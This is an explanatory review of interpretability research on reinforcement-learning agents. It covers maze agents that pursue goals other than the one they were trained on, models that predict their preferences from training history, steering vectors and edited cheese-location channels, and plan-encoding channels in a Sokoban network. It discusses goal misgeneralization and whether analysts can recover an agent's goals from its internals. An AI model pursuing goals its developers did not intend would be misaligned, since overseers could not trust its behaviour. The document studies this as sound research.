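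They built a simpler game with 5 by 5 mazes, no dead ends and objects that stay visible in the small picture. They then trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training levels. Most agents still strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but several had no preference. Between a yellow gem and a green line, many preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. Most of these agents navigated the maze equally well.

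The explanation is that the network receives a picture as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is full red plus full green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line in either the red or the green grid. Against a black background, a green line is absent from the red grid, so an agent that relies on that grid will see only the gem. To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds and gave them a choice between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly. Their preferences between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the gem to the red line, so the apparent choice between colour and shape largely reflects which grid an agent relies on.

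Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents to reach a red line on black, which shows up in only one grid. These agents should all have learned the same thing, but about half preferred a yellow line and half a red gem, and the researchers could not explain why. Among 512 agents trained on a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly capable.

### Twelve goals and 298 agents

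These experiments each offer the agent a few alternatives, whereas Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measured preferences over a whole set of objects, for agents with many different training histories. Their agent moves through a generated 8 by 8 maze in which each square is a wall with probability 0.2. It gets +1 for reaching the goal object and −0.1 for every other step, and the episode ends after at most 200 steps. The twelve possible goals are a cross, diamond, plus or ring, each in black, red or blue.

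Each stage of training lasts 3 million steps and has a single goal. Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the twelve goals, then trained copies of each agent for a second stage, one on each of the eight red and black goals. They left out blue second goals because these would have mirrored the red ones. This produced 12 one-stage and 96 two-stage agents. Another 190 agents trained with a distractor in the maze, an object that gave no reward, bringing the total to 298.

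In the tests, each maze contained two objects. Brown and Young added the colour green and two shapes that no agent had met in training, a circle and a hollow diamond, making 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Every agent played 100 episodes with every pair, about 8.2 million episodes in total, and Brown and Young recorded which object the agent reached first, if any.

Nothing in training required these choices to be consistent. To check whether they were, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. If objects A and B have scores V(A) and V(B), the agent should choose A over B with probability

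1 / (1 + 10^(−(V(A) − V(B))/400))

An object that leads another by 200 points has a 76% chance of being chosen over it. If A leads B by 200 and B leads C by 200, the agent should choose A over C 91% of the time. No set of scores would fit an agent that usually chose A over B, B over C and C over A. Brown and Young fitted the scores on three quarters of each agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. The agent reached the higher-scoring object more often in 89.73% of held-out pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, after excluding near-ties where the two rates differed by less than ten percentage points.

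The scores depended on training history partly because some features were more salient than others, meaning that agents trained on them went on to value them more. Shape generally mattered more than colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, although one trained on a red diamond preferred red things and cared only a little about diamonds. Crosses were the most salient feature, and black, the colour of the maze walls, was the least. Langosco and colleagues saw colour matter more than shape with the yellow gem, but they also used different networks and pictures, so neither ranking can be relied on to predict what another agent will value.

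Preferences from the first stage also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses, but it still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, even though they earned it no reward in the second stage.

Training order affected the agent's preferences when the two goals shared a feature. When an agent was trained on a red diamond and then a red cross, the second stage mainly strengthened its preference for red, and it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. When the red cross came first, the preference for crosses was often much stronger. Brown and Young found no strong order effects for goals with no feature in common.

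### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young then built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its list of training goals. They call the method latent policy gradients, because it replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten hidden (latent) numbers and simulates training on those.

1. Describe each object by ten features, four colours and six shapes, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for the rest. Call this list φ.
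2. Give the object the value v = φ · Sw, where w holds the ten latent numbers and S is a fixed table that controls how fast each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects another.
3. Turn values into choices. With objects a and b in the maze, the agent reaches a first with probability exp(v_a) / (exp(v_a) + exp(v_b) + 1). The 1 stands for reaching neither.
4. Simulate a stage of training. With only the goal in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability p = exp(v) / (1 + exp(v)). Adjust w in 100 small steps to increase p + τh(p), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is a bonus for randomness and τ is its weight.
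5. For a second stage, start from the w that the first stage produced.

The adjustment in step 4 follows the gradient (1 − τv) p(1 − p) Sᵀφ. It shrinks to zero when the goal's value reaches 1/τ, so the simulation ends with the goal at that value. The fitted τ is 0.698, which makes the final value 1.43 and means that the simulated agent reaches its goal 81% of the time. Every other object o changes in proportion to its similarity to the goal g:

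new v(o) = old v(o) + (1/τ − old v(g)) · K(o, g) / K(g, g)

Here K(o, g) is the sum of the similarities between the features of o and those of g, with each similarity taken from the table SSᵀ. This rule explains the order effect. If values start at zero, training on a red diamond also raises the red cross to 0.60, because both are red. The second stage then has to add only 0.83, not 1.43, and part of that goes to red. The cross shape ends up worth 0.36, compared with 0.97 after training on the red cross alone. In animal conditioning, a similar effect is called blocking.

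All 298 agents share one S, one τ and one starting value for w, which together comprise 57 fitted numbers. Brown and Young measured the model's error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between predicted and observed outcomes, which is zero for a perfect prediction.

| Prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| Equal chances for every outcome | 0.368 |
| Model that uses only the last stage | 0.204 |
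| Model that ignores the order of the stages | 0.153 |
| Full model | 0.151 |
| Separate scores fitted to each agent's own choices | 0.092 |

The error rose only slightly, to 0.153, for training histories that Brown and Young had held out. A model fitted only to one-stage agents predicted the behaviour of two-stage agents with an error of 0.185, about half the error from assuming equal chances. The full model correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of clear-cut pairs, or 79.0% when Brown and Young removed episodes that ended at neither object and rescaled the rest.

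The evidence comes from one kind of network, one training algorithm, one sort of maze and at most two stages. The model also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Each training history had only one seed. Brown and Young argue that their many similar histories serve much the same purpose as repeated runs, which is reasonable for the averages. But Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results make it hard to tell how much of any single agent's preferences came from its history rather than luck.

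### Two right answers

An answer key for reading goals out of networks therefore needs to list both the goal an agent was trained on and the goal it pursues. The CoinRun agent was trained to collect coins, but the goal it pursued was, roughly, to move right. An analyst who answered "move right" would have identified only the pursued goal. Because both goals led to the same behaviour throughout training, nobody could read the training goal from the network, and an analyst who answered "coins" would be relying on what game designers usually reward.

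The goal an agent is trained on is known before training starts. Identifying the goal it learned requires an experiment on each trained network, since even a new seed can change it, and the experimenters have to think of the alternatives to test. For an agent trained to reach a coin, moving the coin was not enough to distinguish "move right" from "go to the wall", so the experimenters also had to test it with a wall it could walk through.

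Preferences over many objects might seem to offer a shortcut from the second entry to the first, which is to name the object that the agent likes best. Brown and Young do not report how often that object was a training goal, though they have released the data needed to count. Their model suggests that the shortcut can fail. These are the values it gives for an agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross, calculated from the published similarities with all values starting at zero:

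| Object | After the blue diamond | After the red cross as well | Same goals, opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue diamond | 1.43 | 1.30 | 1.43 |
| Red cross | −0.17 | 1.43 | 1.25 |
| Blue cross | 0.68 | **1.68** | **1.63** |
| Red diamond | 0.59 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

After one stage, the predicted favourite is the training goal. After two, it is the blue cross, because it combines a feature from each goal, even though it never earned the agent a reward. Using the fitted starting value, which is slightly negative, widens the blue cross's lead over the red cross (2.21 against 1.43). These predictions agree with what Brown and Young measured in the real agent, which valued blue objects, diamonds and crosses.

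Brown and Young predict behaviour from training history, the reverse of a blind analyst's task. An analyst could try to use their model by calculating the preferences that every possible history would produce and choosing the history that best matches the agent's preferences. Brown and Young did not try this, and it would be a multiple-choice test that used none of the agent's internals. The last two columns of the table suggest that the order of the training stages would be hard to recover this way. Reversing the stages leaves the same favourite and moves no value by more than about 0.2, a difference that a change of seed might well hide.

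## The maze network whose goal channels were found and edited

Tests in new levels can show which goal an agent pursues, but not how its network computes its choices. Mini and colleagues looked for that computation in one of the fifteen maze networks. They chose it because they knew it misgeneralized and because its 15 convolutional layers and millions of weights make it hard to understand.

During this network's training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right 5 by 5 squares. With a region that size, the mouse couldn't just go to the corner square and also had to find the cheese once it got close. In new mazes, the trained mouse sometimes goes to the cheese, sometimes to the corner and occasionally to neither.

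### Predicting which way the mouse turns

The mazes have no loops, so only one direct path joins any two squares. The paths from the start to the cheese and to the corner often run together and then split at what Mini and colleagues call a decision square. They ran the mouse in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and had the cheese outside the top-right 5 by 5 region. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these, so always predicting "cheese" would be right equally often.

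To improve on that, they used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability. They tried eleven measurements of each maze and kept three:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

These three distances predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of held-out mazes, cutting the error rate from 28.6% to 17.6%. The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when any of the distances was greater. The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most. Accuracy fell to 75.9% without it, whereas leaving out either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point.

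The third measurement, straight-line distance, is surprising. A mouse that simply maximised discounted reward would ignore it and count steps, because it can't walk through walls. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby helps prompt the mouse to pursue it. They are less sure of this than of the effect of steps, with good reason, since the two distances from the decision square have a correlation of 0.886. They kept both distances because the signs of their effects stayed the same in 2,000 random splits of the data, while those of the rejected measurements flipped.

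Co-author Monte M plotted the chance of finding the cheese against its position relative to the corner. The mouse always found the cheese when it was inside the 5 by 5 region. Outside that region, the chance fell with distance, though not linearly. He pointed out that this is not direct evidence of causation.

The regression shows that the network's choice isn't random. Mini and colleagues also take it as evidence that the network has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues. But a single rule that weighed distances would be just as predictable, so evidence for separate goals has to come from the network's internals.

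### Eleven channels chosen by eye

The search for the channels began when a researcher looked through those that the cheese vector altered and noticed channel 55, which had positive values around the cheese and negative values elsewhere. The team then used a maze editor that redrew the activations whenever they moved the cheese. Of the 128 channels in that layer, they picked eleven in which a patch of high values followed the cheese. They set no numerical threshold for choosing them.

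They tested the choice of these eleven channels by resampling. In each of 200 mazes, they put the mouse at the decision square and replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. The mouse's most likely move changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

We shouldn't expect the first figure to be near 100%, because a different cheese position often calls for the same turn and the mouse ignores some cheese. The mouse headed for the cheese's position in the maze that supplied the replacement activations if that position was near the top-right corner, but generally carried on to the corner if it was far away. The 11% suggests that the channels also carry some other information.

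In a broader test described in an appendix, Mini and colleagues averaged the change in the mouse's action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes. As a control, they did the same with eleven of the other channels, chosen at random.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

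The position of the cheese made a difference for the cheese channels but little for the control channels. If the cheese channels carried only that position, though, the 0.88% would be close to zero. Mini and colleagues call the result somewhat weaker than they expected. They suggest that they may have picked channels with an unusually large effect on the mouse's actions, and that averaging over all squares can hide a few large changes in important places. Both explanations are plausible, since most squares in a maze are corridors where the mouse has no real choice.

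### Moving the mouse with one number

If the rest of the network uses channel 55 to locate the cheese, then a false activation in that channel should send the mouse to the wrong place. Mini and colleagues set one of the channel's activations to +5.5 and let the rest of the network run as usual. To target a square, they scaled its position on the 25 by 25 game grid down to the channel's 16 by 16 grid, so column 20 becomes 20 × 16/25 = 12.8, or roughly column 13. The mouse often walked towards the false location and ignored the real cheese. The edit changed only one of the layer's 32,768 activations, but +5.5 is higher than real cheese produces, and the researchers had tuned the value by hand on one maze.

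To measure how well such edits work, they calculated a normalized path probability. Take the direct path of t steps from the start s₀ to the target, with action aᵢ at square sᵢ. The score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of those actions:

P_path = [π(a₀ | s₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · … · π(aₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₁)]^(1/t)

For a path of three steps with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and the score is its cube root, 0.71. Taking the root makes paths of different lengths comparable, since a mouse that takes each correct step with probability 0.9 scores 0.9 on a path of any length.

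The score can be much higher than the rate at which the mouse follows the whole path. For example, the mouse might take nineteen steps of a twenty-step path with certainty but make the correct turn at the one fork with a probability of 0.05. It would then follow the path one time in twenty, but its score would be 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.86.

In 13 by 13 mazes without cheese, editing channel 55 alone gave an average score of 0.647 over all target squares. Editing all eleven channels, by setting one activation in each to +1.0, gave 0.695. If every step of a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would walk it without a mistake 1.3% of the time. At 0.695, it would do so 2.6% of the time. In real paths, the probability varies more from step to step, and the averages mix squares that the mouse would pass anyway with squares it rarely visits.

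Edits worked less well in larger mazes and for targets farther from the path between the start and the top-right corner. With the seven most effective channels edited, the score was about 0.9 for squares on that path and below 0.3 for squares 25 steps away from it. Even at 25 steps, the score was higher than the unedited network's.

Putting real cheese on the target square attracted the mouse more strongly than any of the edits did. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms, which they had not found. Every later layer gets its input through the edited layer, so any information about the cheese that they use must be in that layer's 32,768 activations. Whatever the edits missed is therefore in the other 117 channels, or in finer patterns within the eleven that a single large activation doesn't reproduce.

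### A vector for the cheese and a vector for the corner

The researchers calculated the cheese vector with the mouse at the start square and subtracted it at every later square, where the picture and the activations are different. Subtracting it at the start square would prove nothing, because that gives the activations for the maze without cheese. Across 100 mazes, subtracting the vector cut the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03. Adding random numbers of a similar size made the mouse's moves incoherent, so the effect did not come from disturbance alone.

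Mini and colleagues conclude that subtracting the vector probably hides the cheese at one location. In several mazes, subtraction had the same effect as deleting the cheese from the picture, although in a few it did not. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. This interpretation could also explain why adding the vector had almost no effect, since the mouse can already see the cheese. The researchers had first thought that the vector might hold a general motivation to get cheese, but then adding it should have made the mouse seek cheese more, and it should have worked in any maze.

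Turner, another co-author, then looked for a vector that would send the mouse to the top-right corner. In many mazes, walls cut off that corner and the mouse stops short of it. A colleague had noticed that the mouse was more likely to go to the top right when the highest reachable square there was closer to the true corner. Turner therefore edited the picture of the maze to open a path to the corner, and subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the edited one. He had given this first attempt a 30% chance of working. Adding the vector made the mouse go all the way to the corner in several mazes, instead of stopping in a dead end below it.

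Subtracting the top-right vector did not make the mouse avoid the corner, which Turner could not explain. The vector usually had less effect in small mazes than in large ones. Multiplying it by 5 still gave sensible behaviour in one maze, but multiplying it by 20 ruined the mouse's choices. A vector from one maze often worked in others, but sometimes failed in odd ways. In one maze, it seemed to make the mouse go up and then right rather than to the corner, and a vector from a small maze drew the mouse to the middle of a larger one.

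When Turner subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector in the same run, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner. This suggests that the network handles the two attractions at least partly separately, which the regression could not show.

### The other fourteen networks

The fifteen networks differ only in n, the size of the cheese region, so they would be a ready-made test of whether someone could read a training setting from a network's internals. An appendix by Mini and colleagues compares the thirteen with n from 3 to 15, but only by behaviour. They repeated the regression for each of these networks on about 550 mazes. The networks with n = 1 and n = 2 did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5 by 5 squares.

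In all thirteen networks, the mouse was less likely to reach cheese that was further from the corner or more steps from the decision square. Greater straight-line distance from the decision square also made success less likely in nine networks, but it had no effect in three and made success slightly more likely in one.

These results would be little help in recovering n. The published coefficients for distance from the corner do not move steadily toward zero as the cheese region grows, although one might expect that distance to matter less to a mouse trained with a larger region. They are −1.28 for n = 5, −2.29 for n = 13 and −1.73 for n = 15. Mini and colleagues also warn against relying on the size of these coefficients.

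Before trying the cheese vector on the other networks, Turner deliberately avoided seeing any results for them and recorded an 80% probability that the method would clearly work on at least 7 of the 14. It worked on every network whose mouse ever went out of its way for cheese, although n = 2 was ambiguous and the result for n = 14 was less clean. Adding the vector made the mouse seek cheese more for n = 6, in the maze he tried, but not for n = 5.

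Turner was blind to the results but knew n for every network he loaded. Neither he nor Mini and colleagues tried to work out n from the activations or weights. It would be easy to remove the labels from the fifteen networks, shuffle the networks and ask an analyst to order them by n. But with only one network for each value of n, the analyst could not tell differences caused by n from those caused by the random seed.

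### What people expected to find

Before publishing, TurnTrout (Turner's name on the forum) posted a description of the network and its training and invited readers to predict the results. Team members had also recorded their own predictions throughout the project to guard against hindsight bias.

One reader gave a 90% probability that some positive activation would represent where the mouse was trying to go, so that changing it would change the route, at least in some situations, and an 80% probability that at least five channels would be easy to interpret. Both predictions fit what the team found. Another reader, who had already talked to the team about the results, expected the mouse to head for the top right unless it came within about five squares of the cheese. This reader was right that the mouse's distance from the cheese mattered, but left out the distance between the cheese and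 the corner, which was the best predictor.

These readers knew the game and the training region when they predicted how the network would be organised, and the questionnaire described possible findings, including an activation that marks the mouse's destination. Their success suggests that analysts can form useful expectations about a network before examining its internals, but a blind analyst would have to do so without knowing that the maze contained cheese.

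### Later work on the same network

The eleven channels are about halfway through the network. Another researcher studied its last convolutional layer by comparing activations in two mazes that differed in a single wall, which determined whether the path to the cheese began by going up or right. The activations of channel 121 differed greatly between the two. In eight mazes made by rotating this pair, the channel's activations added up to more than 35 in the two where the path led up, and to less than 11 in the other six.

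The researcher then took 25 by 25 mazes with the mouse at a decision square and selected those where the total was above 30. If the cheese was in the 5 by 5 training region, the path to it was almost always up, and the mouse went up. If the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went up in about 95% of the mazes, but that was usually the way to the corner. Channel 73 showed the same pattern for moves to the right. When the cheese was outside the training region and the total was high, the mouse went right in 98% of mazes, towards the cheese in 33% and towards the corner in 65%.

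To check that channel 121 influences the mouse, the researcher set it to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where a push upwards rarely helps. The mouse reached the cheese in 52% of these mazes, up from 40%. By this stage of the network, some channels seem to represent a move, regardless of its target. Analysts could find such a channel without knowing about cheese by matching its activations to the network's outputs, but they would learn only that the mouse was about to go up, not why.

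Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had less guidance about what to look for. They viewed the first layer's channels one at a time and saw walls, paths and corners, but no channel specific to the mouse or the cheese. In the second of the network's three blocks, they saw channels specific to the mouse but none that responded only to the cheese. This doesn't quite contradict the finding of eleven channels, because Trim and Grayston looked at the block's opening layer and the eleven channels come slightly later. A search by eye is also easier if one moves the cheese and watches what follows it.

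Their other method, the closest to what a blind analyst would use, groups the positions in a layer by how similar their activations are across all the channels, without any labels. It worked well in the first layer, where the groups corresponded to the mouse, the cheese, straight paths and corners. Trim and Grayston recognised these by comparing the groups with the picture. At the layer that contains channel 55, where informed analysts had found the cheese channels, the method gave no clear concepts. One automatic grouping method put most positions in a single group and each of the rest in a group of its own.

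Trim and Grayston also made saliency maps, which show how strongly each part of the picture affects the output. In a maze without cheese, the mouse went up with a probability of more than 80%. In another, with the cheese in the bottom left, the map highlighted the mouse and the top-right area, and only faintly the cheese. To test whether the corner was a stage on the way to the cheese, they placed the mouse there. It moved towards the cheese with a probability of less than 10%. Each observation comes from a single maze. In one case the map highlighted the cheese strongly while the mouse walked the other way, so a bright area on the map does not identify the goal.

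### An agent with several targets

A 2026 project repeated this kind of analysis on Heist, a Procgen game in which the agent must collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open locks and reach a gem. The agent had a network with five convolutional layers and trained for about 800 million steps.

In this network, the targets shared channels. The researcher ran the agent down the same corridor four times, each time with a different object at the end. The same channels were active every time and followed almost the same course, with average correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 in the two layers compared, but the overall level of activation differed. In a maze with no locks, the agent went for the blue key first 93% of the time. When the researcher added 4.8 to every activation in the fourth layer, the agent went for the green key 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key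 in 52% of runs.

The proposed explanation is that strongly negative values mark areas the agent still has to visit, and rise towards zero as it collects each object. Setting the activations to zero in three arms of a four-armed maze made the agent go to the fourth arm every time. This is better evidence than the large offsets, because zero is within the normal range of the activations. It remains unclear why a negative offset favours the red key. Most of the results come from one saved version of one agent.

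A search for channels with a bright patch that follows one object, like that of Mini and colleagues, would have missed this arrangement. The researcher also trained sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which should be active at once. People often use them in the hope that each feature will have a single meaning, but here the features were as mixed as the original channels. Probes found the current target with 99.3% accuracy in the third layer, though they needed labels naming the possible targets.

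### Does channel 55 represent a goal or an object?

A channel that is active wherever the cheese is might only detect cheese. Even a network trained to avoid cheese would need such a detector. Soon after the results appeared, a reader asked on the forum why the researchers described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation, when it could encode only a belief about where the cheese is.

Turner answered that changing where the agent believes the cheese is is one way to redirect its pursuit of cheese. He used "motivation" to mean a part of the network's computation that draws the mouse towards a target, which follows the cheese if there is any. This computation must consist of simple operations, none of which looks like a motivation on its own. The reader replied that editing beliefs would not reliably control a more capable agent with complicated plans, and Turner agreed.

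The experiments rule out the weakest version of the objection, that the network detects cheese but doesn't use the result. Resampling the channels changes the mouse's moves, and editing one of them draws the mouse to an empty square. When the researchers set all of channel 55 to zero, the mouse sought cheese a little less in dozens of mazes, and its behaviour didn't visibly change in any other way.

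An attempt to change another agent's goals failed. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes an agent with about 5 million weights that plays Craftax, a survival game in which it gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. Probes predicted the agent's likely current goals accurately from its activations, but probes trained on the raw observations did equally well. Using the probes' directions as steering vectors did not change what the agent pursued, whereas intervening on the cheese channels did change the maze agent's behaviour.

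A stronger version of the objection still holds. The cheese vector's failures show that it changes what the mouse perceives at one place. False cheese far from the corner often has no effect, just like real cheese there, so whether the mouse pursues a piece of cheese must be determined later in the network. A second mouse, trained with a penalty for touching cheese, could have a channel just like channel 55, and the same edit would drive it away from the chosen square. The two mice would differ in the weights that respond to the channel, and Mini and colleagues did not trace those weights.

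"Cheese-location channel" is a safer description than "goal channel". The evidence about the goal comes from how the mouse's behavior changes when someone edits the channels. The network trained with n = 1 would be a useful comparison. Turner found that cheese doesn't affect its decisions, so if it also has channels that track the cheese, such channels can't be evidence of a goal on their own.

The Craftax work suggests that a goal might also be found in an agent's weights. It trained copies of the agent on other rewards, such as one for hunting cows, and then copied the changed weights into the original. Between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights were enough to make the original perform as well as the retrained copy. This method locates weights connected with a goal, but only after the experimenter has chosen the goal and trained an agent on it.

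### What the analysts had to know

Nearly every step in the study of the maze network relied on knowledge of the game. The table lists these steps and the closest substitute for each that a blind analyst could use, given pictures from the game and a simulator but not told what earned reward.

| Step | Knowledge it used | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the network | That it misgeneralizes | Study whichever network is provided |
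| Predicting choices at decision squares | That cheese and corner are the rival goals | Run the agent in many levels and group the places where it ends up |
| Picking the eleven channels | That cheese matters | Move every kind of object in turn and record which channels respond |
| Resampling | Pairs of mazes with cheese in the same place | Make such pairs for every kind of object |
| Editing channel 55 | Which channel to edit | Edit every channel in turn and see where the agent goes |
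| Scoring the edits | The walls and what each action does | Learn both by trying actions in the simulator |
| Making the cheese vector | That removing the cheese is the right comparison | Paint out each object in turn |
| Making the top-right vector | That an open corner attracts the mouse | Watch the agent for long enough to notice this |

Most of these substitutes are practical. Trim and Grayston found that the colours in the mouse's picture fall into four clusters, for walls, floor, mouse and cheese, so an analyst could list the objects without knowing their purposes. Testing nine target positions in each of the 128 channels would take 1,152 edited runs per maze, which a computer can do quickly. The corner is harder because it isn't an object an analyst can move or erase. Even the informed researchers discovered its influence by watching the mouse.

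All of the substitutes need images from the game, not just the weights, and most also need the simulator. An analyst with both the images and the simulator could learn that the mouse seeks cheese and the top-right corner without examining the network's internals.

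## Plans, movement rules and objects found inside game-playing agents

The maze study shows what attracts the mouse, but not how many of the game's rules its network contains. The eleven cheese channels contain no movement rule, such as that stepping right moves the mouse one square to the right. Researchers have found a rule like this in the weights of a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes.

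### Sokoban and the network that plays it

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and has to push every box onto a target. Walking into a box pushes it one square in the same direction. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make the level impossible to solve.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a recurrent network on 900,000 generated levels. Each level is a 10-by-10 grid with a wall around the edge, four boxes and four targets. The agent earned +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, +10 for finishing the level and −0.1 for every step. The network receives the whole board as an image with one pixel per square, and runs through its three layers three times for every move. Each layer has 32 channels laid out like the board, which also serve as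 the agent's memory.

Guez and colleagues, who proposed this design in 2019, did not build in a simulator of the game or a procedure for searching ahead. Even so, the network does better with extra computation before its first move. When the researchers showed it the opening board for six extra steps, it solved 81.3% of medium-difficulty levels, up from 76.6%.

The researchers began with the agent's activations, where a plan for a particular level would be. Sokoban's rules are the same in every level, so any trace of them is in the weights.

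### Finding plans with probes

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, if it ever does. Its F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases found, was 86.4%. The probe predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps in advance.

The researchers then edited the activations on difficult levels so that the probe would read a different direction. The box went the new way in 49.3% of cases. Many of the failures were pushes that would have ruined the level, so the researchers also counted an edit as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked, which raised the figure to 82.5%. A similar probe for the agent's own route had an F1 score of 72.3%, but edits based on it changed the route in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% by the more generous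 count. The Craftax probes also predicted behaviour well but gave little control over it.

The probes also helped explain why the agent sometimes walks in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. The decoded plan changes faster during these circles than at other times, and making the agent wait for six steps removed about 75% of the early circles. The agent seems to have learned to stall while its plan improves.

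At about the same time, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied another agent of the same design. They call an agent a planner if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and uses them to decide what to do. Before training any probes, they chose two concepts a planner might use for each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it.

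Their smallest probes read only the 32 activations at one square of one layer, and did far better than probes that read the same square of the board itself. The comparison slightly favors the activation probes, because one square of the board doesn't contain enough information to work out a route, but it does show that the network has brought information from elsewhere to that square.

To test whether the agent uses this information, Bush and colleagues rotated and reflected 25 designs of each kind to make 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. A probe has one list of weights for each possible answer. They added the list for "never" to the activations along the short route, and the list for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control,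 they added random numbers of similar size instead.

| Layer edited | Agent takes long route | Same, random numbers | Box takes long route | Same, random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits varied widely from one set of numbers to the next, but the probes' edits did not. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker. It comes from looking at decoded plans, some of which change from an impossible route to a workable one as the network runs. The plans seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time.

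Both teams knew the rules of Sokoban and decided what to look for before they trained a probe. They made the labels by recording what the agent did later, so a blind analyst with a simulator could label the agent's route the same way. But the analyst would have to notice that boxes matter before training a probe about them.

### Reading plans directly from channels

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, re-examined the 2024 network and found that single channels contain the plan. They inspected all 96 channels by eye. In 20 of them, a strong value at a square means the agent will push a box from that square in one particular direction. Another ten encode the agent's own steps in the same way, and 29 combine several directions. They call these 59 the path channels. Of the other 37, eight mark targets and other objects, eight pass the next move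 to the output, and 21 have no clear meaning.

Each direction has several channels, partly because they cover different time ranges. Some predict moves up to about ten steps ahead, and others predict moves ten to fifty steps ahead. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, the long-term channel stores the later push until the earlier one is over.

To check these labels, the researchers repeatedly erased what chosen channels had carried over from the previous step. This cut the share of levels solved by 57.6% for the path channels and by 10.5% for the rest. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels, the same number as in the other group, cut it by 41.3%.

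They also edited channels at 10,000 moments of play to make the agent take a different action, and compared the results with those of the 2024 probes.

| What they edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels that pass the next move to the output | 98.9% to 99.7% |
| Box and agent path channels together | 88.1% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Agent path channels | 53.2% |
| Box probe from 2024 | 82.5% |
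| Agent probe from 2024 | 20.7% |

The highest figures are the least informative because they come from the channels immediately before the output. The box channels score higher than the box probe, but the difference is within the margin of error. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the agent channels score lower because they affect the next move only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included pushes. This may also be why Bush and colleagues could redirect their agent so reliably, since in their levels it was walking towards the boxes.

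### A kernel on a small grid

The next question is how the network builds a plan. A convolutional layer updates each square using a kernel, a 3 by 3 grid of weights that it applies in the same way everywhere on the board. Let R(r, c) be the value of a "push right" channel at row r and column c. The kernel K gives

new R(r, c) = Σ K(i, j) · R(r + i, c + j)

where i and j each run over −1, 0 and 1. Here is a simplified kernel that extends a plan to the right:

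| | Column to the left | Same column | Column to the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row above | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same row | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Row below | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 1 in the centre of the kernel preserves the existing plan, and the 1 on its left copies in the value of the left-hand neighbour. If the plan pushes a box right from column 2, the box arrives in column 3, and the kernel marks column 3 for a push to the right too. A mirror-image kernel, with the outer 1 on the right, extends the plan backwards. If a box must be pushed right from column 7, it can get there by being pushed right from column 6, so this kernel marks column 6 for a push to the right.

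In a grid of three rows and eight columns, a box is in column 2 of the middle row and a target is in column 8. The network starts the plan at both the box and the square just before the target. We apply both kernels together, so each square's new value is the sum of its own value and those of its left and right neighbours, capped at 1.

| Middle row | 1 | 2 (box) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 (target) |
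|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One update, without stop signals | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One update, with stop signals | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
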